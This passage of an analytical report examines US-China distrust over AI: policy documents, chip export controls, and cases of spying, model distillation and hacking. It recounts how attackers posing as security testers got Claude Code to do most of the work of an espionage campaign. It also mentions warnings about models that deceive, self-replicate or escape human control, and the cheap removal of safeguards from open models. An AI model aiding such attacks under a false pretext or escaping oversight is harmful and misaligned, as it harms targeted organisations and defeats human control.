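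Chinese writers also track how their country's models rank against foreign ones. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, describes an escalating "model race" in a tone that American readers would find familiar. He reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 to first place in a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

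The economic and strategic uses of AI are also hard to separate. A country whose factories, laboratories and power grids run on AI will be richer, and a richer country can afford stronger armed forces. An American planner could therefore worry about AI Plus even if every official involved cared only about productivity. Likewise, the American plan to export chips and models to allies would both earn money for American companies and make other countries dependent on them.

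The clearest remaining difference is that the US Action Plan treats leadership in AI as something only one side can win, while China's 2017 plan aims for a "world-leading" level, which more than one country could reach at once. Officials who believe only one side can lead have less reason to share anything.

### How each government describes the other

The White House's Action Plan treats China mainly as a rival that must not get the best chips and as a bad influence on international standards. It also tells government scientists to test Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Other parts of the American government are harsher, as the FBI and the NSA showed with their accusation in September 2026. The home page of the administration's new AI website, by contrast, does not mention China.

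Five days after that accusation, Chen's essay appeared in a magazine published by China's internet regulator. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives his six risks at length:

- Hostile forces can threaten China's political system and ideology with AI-generated rumours.
- New models make cyberattacks much cheaper. Chen named two American ones, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
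- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, and careless Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign AI products.
- Certain countries restrict access to technology in the name of national security, through blacklists, technical controls and closed models.
- Opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility make society harder to govern.
- AI is changing warfare, with the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as his example.

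Every item except the one about governing society mentions a foreign rival or hostile group. This is partly to be expected from the head of a spy agency, whose job is to look for enemies. The order of the list is more revealing, because Chen began with the safety of the political system. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, similarly argues that China's pursuit of AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control. When Chinese officials speak of keeping AI safe and controllable, they may mean both that it should obey its operators and that it should not expose the public to forbidden ideas. An American negotiator could agree with the first aim but find the second repellent.

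Chen's warning about foreign AI products resembles the White House's plan to test Chinese models for propaganda. Both governments worry about their citizens using the other country's models, though Chen was more concerned about data leaving China and the White House about ideas entering the United States.

In a piece published in November, Qing wrote that "individual countries" had treated AI too broadly as a security matter, imposed repeated export controls, and bypassed the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. As a result, he argued, trust between the great powers kept falling, and cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment could hardly advance. He attributed the distrust almost entirely to conduct, all of it on one side, and did not discuss what American officials say provoked the controls.

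### Warnings about losing control

The two governments might trust each other more on dangers that threaten both. Wasil and Durgin looked for common ground on such dangers in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which compiles public statements from each country about the worst things AI might do, such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction or escaping human control.

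They started their Chinese search with the usual term for AGI and found further terms in the results, including those for existential risk and for alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. They prioritized officials and senior academics likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. The American search was similar and focused on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

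Experts in both countries worried about the same things. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". In Washington, four senators warned of AI that could help make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. The two countries' documents also differed. Chinese documents included rules against content that "violates core Socialist values", while American documents described a new AI Safety Institute that was meant to lead an international network, which China had not joined.

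Wasil and Durgin searched only for people who took extreme risks seriously, so their collection of quotations could not show how common such views were, and they said it was neither systematic nor comprehensive. It also contained fewer official Chinese sources than its subject suggests. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, four came from scientists and three from the standards committee, and two of those three were about forbidden content. One of the quotations presented as American came from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian scientist testifying to the Senate. The study was good evidence that experts in the two countries shared a vocabulary for these dangers in 2024, but weaker evidence of what either country's leaders believed.

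In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety". That same year, a group of Chinese institutions formed a national association to work on AI safety with foreign partners. In September 2026 Trump called safety concerns a "hoax" and suggested that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Two months later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails".

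In China, scientists raised the subject first, and the leadership later took it up. The People's Daily article *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026) discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the scientists in the 2024 collection. In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" (quoted in the People's Daily cybersecurity article *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线*, 2026).

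Qing's essay, published on November 16th in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, went further. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion, and that the result could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter web version published eleven days later, kept the passage.

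The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing devoted far more space to unequal access to AI, slow international negotiations and conflicting national rules, and he did not call for anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own opinion, with no change of policy behind it. Chen's list of six risks, from only two months earlier, did not include loss of human control. One sentence does not establish the Chinese government's settled view, but the Party's theory journal has now published an idea that Chinese scientists had earlier raised in academic papers.

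Qing advised starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust through projects with visible results. This resembles Jervis's suggestion of dividing a large bargain into many small ones. It differs from Xiao's account of Chinese diplomacy, in which trust must exist before cooperation can start. But a government could cooperate faithfully on flood forecasts for years without revealing anything about how it would behave over a dangerous AI model.

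### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the strong version of the AI race story is largely a Western construction. In that version, the US and China are both racing for AI that would give the winner a lasting advantage over the rest of the world.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the thinking behind it the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, whoever first gets AI to do AI research will pull away from everyone else, and will eventually be able to disarm its rivals or force them to stop their own AI programmes. The people the paper quotes in support of parts of this doctrine include Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Dan Hendrycks, who all work in the United States. That fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument,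 although people who publish in English are also easier for Western researchers to find.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to consolidate its advantage indefinitely. His disagreement with the race story is about what China is trying to do.

Chinese policy gives good reason to doubt that Beijing sees AI as a race to superintelligence. Neither the 2017 plan nor AI Plus sets a target for superintelligence, and Yang's essay treats AI as a tool for industry. Officials in Beijing hesitated over whether to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, which would be strange if they thought a few months' lead might decide everything. China's best companies also release open-weight models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, as Zhou points out with some pride. A government convinced that the first superintelligence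 would rule the world would have good reason to stop them.

Those who think China is in the race can point to evidence from its leaders and companies. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among companies aiming for superintelligence. The headline they cite describes AGI, rather than superintelligence, as the company's main objective, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs reports that, more recently, Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese companies can also build very large models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

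jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If so, they may be underestimating where their own plans lead. A laboratory that succeeds in getting AI to do its research might reach superintelligence without ever having made it a goal, and an American watching from outside would see much the same behaviour either way.

Another possible explanation for China's open models and modest official targets is that it cannot yet do more. Yang admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software for building AI. He hopes that outside pressure will free China from what he calls the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. This may reflect a preference for efficiency or a way of coping with a shortage. Companies that trail the leaders often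 publish their models to attract users, and might stop if they pulled ahead. What China does once it has enough chips would be better evidence, but nobody has been able to observe that yet.

Much of the dispute comes from using "race" to mean different things. Chinese companies are competing with American ones to build better models, and some want to build AGI or something beyond it. There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders believe the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, or that they have organised national policy around that belief. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the leadership, at least so far. But American strategies that describe a race for superintelligence give Chinese leaders a reason to change their minds.

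### Translation, audiences and broken promises

Some of the alarm over Chinese texts comes from their translation into English. The 2017 plan said that by 2030 China should become the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can mean either "the world's primary centre" or "a major world centre". A widely cited English translation chose "primary", which suggests that every other country must come second. The plan is ambitious in either translation, however, because the same sentence sets the goal of reaching a "world-leading" level.

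The term "military-civil fusion" has caused more trouble. The Chinese, *junmin ronghe*, could equally well be translated as "civil-military integration", a phrase American officials used in the 1990s for their own efforts to buy more commercial technology for the military. "Fusion" suggests that the two sectors have become one, and American officials have often read it that way, concluding that any Chinese company or university might pass its work to the People's Liberation Army. Many Chinese companies would say that they sell to civilians and have no such role. In recent years Chinese officials have used the term less and spoken instead of "integrated national strategic systems". Americans who trust China could take this as a sign that the policy has faded, while those who don't would suspect that officials hid it because foreigners had noticed. The wording alone is not enough to tell which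 interpretation is right.

Even Qing's warning about human survival depends on how one term is translated. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which could describe the rapid progress of the past few years. The rest of the sentence, about AI goals that depart from human expectations, makes "explosion" the more likely meaning.

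Governments also tell different audiences different things. Chen's article in Chinese blamed new cyber dangers on models from American companies and named two. China Daily's English report on it, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, says only that "some countries and organizations" have acquired such abilities, and leaves out Chen's reference to the war with Iran. The omissions may have been a diplomatic courtesy shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, or the English article may simply have been shorter. Someone who read only the English version would underestimate how worried China's top spy is about the United States.

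Texts that tell a government's own officials what to do are usually better evidence of its aims than speeches to foreigners. China's AI Plus targets matter because ministries and provinces have to act on them. But local officials can be too eager. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. A foreign analyst who added up all the provincial plans would have overestimated the national drive Xi wanted.

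Governments sometimes act against their own strategies and speeches. The Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries, but less than five months later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Qing condemned unilateral export controls about a year after Beijing had tightened its own controls on rare earth exports.

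## Chip controls, limits on Chinese AI and Beijing's countermeasures

On October 7th 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials said that China's armed forces could use the chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and that its police could use them for surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Both governments have repeated much the same arguments in every round of controls since.

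### Closing the gaps

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 chip and kept selling it to China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under control, and extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. American officials thought they were closing a loophole, but Chinese buyers saw them ban a chip that had been legal under the earlier rule.

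In October 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a scheme for trusted foreign data centres. The bureau explained in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that foreign adversaries were seeking advanced chips and supercomputing capacity. In December it again changed its controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

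In Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the widest rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set out to require licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, to control the trained parameters of some closed models. The rule exempted 18 allies and partners from the chip controls, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade-law summary. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that this left companies unsure which parts still applied.

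### The H20 and the alleged backdoors

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. It had only about 15% of the computing power of the company's leading chip at the time, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because buyers might use it in a supercomputer. Sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

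The reasons officials gave for the change had little to do with supercomputers. Bessent said the chip had been useful in trade negotiations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough American technology to get them "addicted" to it.

On July 31st 2025, about two weeks after Lutnick's interview, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches, and Chinese regulators have published no technical evidence of either.

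The suspicion did have some basis. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks, and eight days before the summons the White House had recommended exploring them in its Action Plan. The checks were meant to catch smugglers. A server at a known place can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Location checks do not require a way to switch the chip off, but a Chinese company that cannot inspect Nvidia's designs has to trust that there isn't one.

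Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's remarks had offended some of them. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which makes almost seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. The American government published the formal rule in the Federal Register (2026) in January. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and they could ship China no more than half the number of chips they sold at home. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because a Taiwanese company makes them, they had to travel to America first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that they incurred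 a 25% tariff before going on to China.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then, Washington had licensed a growing number of buyers. The delay was largely on the Chinese side, where officials issued the first import licences only in August. Even then, companies had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

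American rules set a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies seeking H200s for data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Hong Kong was a way around the conflicting rules, since the United States treats it as part of China while Beijing does not count it as part of the mainland. This may be why so many chips ended up there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put the number at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

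The figure of 600,000 H200s may be too high. Judging by server prices in the same article, that many would have cost well over $10 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in late October. However, Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold. On November 17th its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s.

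### Why the reversals did damage

American security arguments became less believable when the administration stopped sales of a weak chip on security grounds, then approved a much stronger one eight months later and took 25% of the proceeds. A Chinese official could conclude that security had never been the reason for the ban, or that it was the reason but Washington would set it aside for money. Chinese officials could at least have learned from a steady ban what Americans were afraid of.

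The concessions did little to repair trust. They were not costly signals in Kydd's sense, because a government that wanted to keep China dependent would also have allowed sales of the H20 chip, and Lutnick had said on television that dependence was the aim.

Beijing also could not be sure that the sales would continue. Companies that build on Nvidia's chips write their software for them, and switching later is expensive. Beijing could believe that Trump sincerely meant to allow the H200 and still expect him, or the next president, to change the policy after Chinese companies had come to rely on the chip. Keeping most of the chips out was a reasonable precaution, though it hindered Chinese AI companies that wanted them. Americans who had defended the sales as a way to keep China on American technology took it as evidence that Beijing was determined to become independent whatever Washington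 offered.

The reversals may be unplanned, since American agencies disagree with one another and the same agency sometimes moves in both directions. The technology publication The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. His bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also issued the November 2026 restrictions, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed them. Beijing may find this hard to distinguish from a deliberate strategy of offering and withdrawing.

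### Data centres abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The bureau says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's calculating speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips with the same score. A data centre would therefore reach the limit with little more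 than a third as many of these chips. The total includes the compute provided to all its Chinese customers, across any sites it runs as one system.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) reports that Commerce officials will review applications case by case. The United States also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted American companies there. Morrison Foerster adds that the bureau made contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so data-centre owners who thought they had followed the rules may find that the American government disagrees.

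China's foreign ministry called the measures "typical economic coercion" and said they went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures. Accusing Washington of breaking an agreement is more serious than complaining about lost business, but neither ministry specified which commitment had been broken. The accusation was easier to believe in China because the rule took effect on November 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

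### Chinese models in America

American restrictions also cover Chinese AI products. On October 19th 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, including from software supplied by other companies. It cited the risk that sensitive data would reach China. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that there was no public evidence that any agency had been using DeepSeek. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) described the order as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies", which made it sound wider than it was.

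A month later the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an inquiry into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think the models will be harder to remove, because anyone can copy, adapt and rename them.

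According to the companies' evidence, reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the food-delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both the chairs and the companies say that American developers offer nothing as good for the price.

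The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Dependence is also a smaller risk than the comparison with Huawei suggests. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models, but China cannot take back a model that DoorDash has already downloaded. DoorDash would lose access to later versions, which would matter more the longer American alternatives lagged behind. The chairs have a stronger case when they say that a model might behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, because nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule this out.

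They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight alternatives, but not banning the models from ordinary business (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts had already dismissed the inquiry as politically driven, attributed it to fear of losing technological hegemony and warned that it would raise costs for Americans.

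In the headline of *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), its press release for the inquiry, the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. Lutnick had used the same word 16 months earlier to describe his own plan. Officials in each country fear that the other will use a strategy that someone on their own side has recommended.

### Beijing's controls

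China's strongest countermeasure is its hold over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced large tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Buyers who wanted the materials for advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, would need case-by-case approval.

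China's commerce ministry said foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had pointed a "bazooka" at the industrial base of the free world. To Beijing, the rare earth controls looked like a response in kind, because ten days earlier Washington had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The United States had also long claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which Chinese spokesmen call "long-arm jurisdiction".

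The two governments also described the truce later that autumn differently. The White House presented it as effectively removing Chinese mineral controls going back to 2023. China announced only a one-year suspension of the October measures and kept the licensing system it had created in April. Americans who relied on the White House's account would see any later licence delay as a broken promise.

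Beijing also tries to keep people and companies from leaving. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent in the case of Huawei's finance chief, who spent almost three years under house arrest in Canada at America's request.

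In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened a review the following month, and in April 2026 the country's planning agency blocked the purchase. The decision showed American investors that moving a company abroad might not free it from Beijing's control. The United States has similar rules. It has restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China since 2022 and has limited American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025.

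### How far China trails

Chinese companies are far behind American ones in compute but only slightly behind in model quality. Estimates of the compute gap are rough and somewhat old. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide list of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The list covered only a fraction of such machines and sorted them by location, so China's share excluded whatever Chinese companies rented abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who favours strict controls, forecast in late 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for 2026 would supply only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

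The model gap is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3rd the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. These figures leave out unreleased models, and developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

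The House chairs say it is no longer safe to assume that China is six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a Chinese model that in September 2026 matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, five months after that model's limited release. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the chairs' conclusion depends on a small difference between imprecise estimates. Their stronger argument is that anyone can download the Chinese model and, for a few thousand dollars, remove its safeguards.

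American supporters of the controls cite the compute gap as evidence that the controls work, and often attribute the small model gap to copying by Chinese companies. Opponents reply that if China is only three months behind after four years of restrictions, the controls have failed. Chinese commentators cite the small model gap as proof of their engineers' skill. Together, the two figures can alarm both governments, because Americans see a rival that could catch up quickly with more chips, while Chinese officials see a foreign government holding back good engineers.

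### Defence or containment

American officials describe the controls as a narrow defence. Sullivan called this "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few sensitive technologies and open trade in the rest. The description has some merit, since the limits are technical and weaker products remain legal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

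The rules have a broader purpose than keeping chips from the Chinese army. The November rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, whether or not it works with the army. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, which would be unnecessary if the rule covered only military work. The H200 rule limits the total number of chips China can buy, but this does not prevent any particular chip from reaching the army. In explaining that rule, the bureau cited the goals of maintaining America's "technological superiority" and ensuring that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on complying with the rules, describes the larger aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies need for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

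Washington replies that military and civilian AI cannot be separated, and that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse if the army asked for its models. This is a serious reason for a wide rule, but in giving it Washington concedes that the rule is wide. China's term for the policy, containment, is fair if it means trying to keep China behind in frontier AI, but goes too far if it means holding down China's whole economy. Most trade between the two countries falls outside these rules, and a government trying to hold down the whole economy would not have offered the H200.

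China's controls do not match its own description of them much better. Its rule on foreign products, with a threshold of 0.1%, covers far more than a concern about weapons would explain. But Beijing has suspended that rule, while the American chip controls have been in force in some form for four years.

Even when a rule's full scope is known, its motive remains uncertain, because several people may support the same restriction for different reasons, such as fear of the Chinese army, a wish to protect American companies or the need for something to trade in the next negotiation. The public record is also lopsided, because American officials publish their rules with pages of explanation, while many Chinese restrictions are private instructions that outsiders learn about from unnamed sources. A simple count of known restrictions would therefore make Washington look more active than Beijing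 even if it were not.

Kress did not say why Nvidia stopped shipping H200s. Beijing's import limits, pressure from Washington or a lack of new orders could each have been the reason, so outsiders may learn little from an action like this alone.

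## Cases of alleged spying, smuggling, model copying and hacking

Many Americans who distrust China over AI have particular incidents in mind, such as an engineer who copied Google's files or a businesswoman who befriended the head of Nvidia. Chinese officials cite their own, mostly hacking by the NSA. Nearly every case includes an accusation that somebody stole, smuggled or broke in, and a second accusation that a government wanted it done or let it happen. The second matters more to trust between the governments and is usually much harder to prove.

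### Linwei Ding and Google's files

In March 2024 the FBI arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), evidence at his trial showed that he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files on Google's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

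Ding's lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets, because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft requires only that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner. For espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would. To prove this, they relied largely on Ding's own statements. He had stressed China's national AI policy in presentations to investors, and in his application to a Shanghai government talent programme he had promised to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

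On August 20th 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The ruling makes sense, because a founder who wants state money will naturally quote state policy, even if no official has asked him to steal.

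Two months later the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups, along with three of its affiliates. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions. China Money Network's summary of the sanctions still described him as convicted of espionage for China and did not mention the judge's ruling that there was too little evidence of a state plot.

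### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

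The attackers got the model to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also produced false information, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic's account of the attacks deserves some weight because the company could see what the attackers asked its model to do, and because it was admitting that its product had been misused, though the admission also advertised how capable the product was. Its case against China is much weaker. Anthropic gave no reasons for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state and published none of the technical traces that outsiders would need to check that claim.

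Anthropic did describe the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which would once have pointed to a government. But in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, it concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". With AI, one person can now do what used to take a skilled team. The company also referred to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign from November 2025, more cautious wording than it had used at the time. When it attributed a different campaign to Russian espionage, it gave some grounds, such as a Russian-speaking operator and a long list of Ukrainian targets.

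Anthropic may have withheld better evidence to avoid teaching future attackers. It banned the accounts and informed the authorities. China usually replies to such accusations that it opposes all hacking and that the accuser should produce proof, and in this case the request for proof is reasonable.

### What the FBI and the NSA alleged

American companies were the first to complain about distillation. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of running coordinated campaigns to harvest their models' answers (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more,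 according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

On September 8th the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect American computer networks, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of Zhipu. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

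The agencies list which American models each company used and for what, but they do not explain how they know. Some of the dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 first came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong end date.

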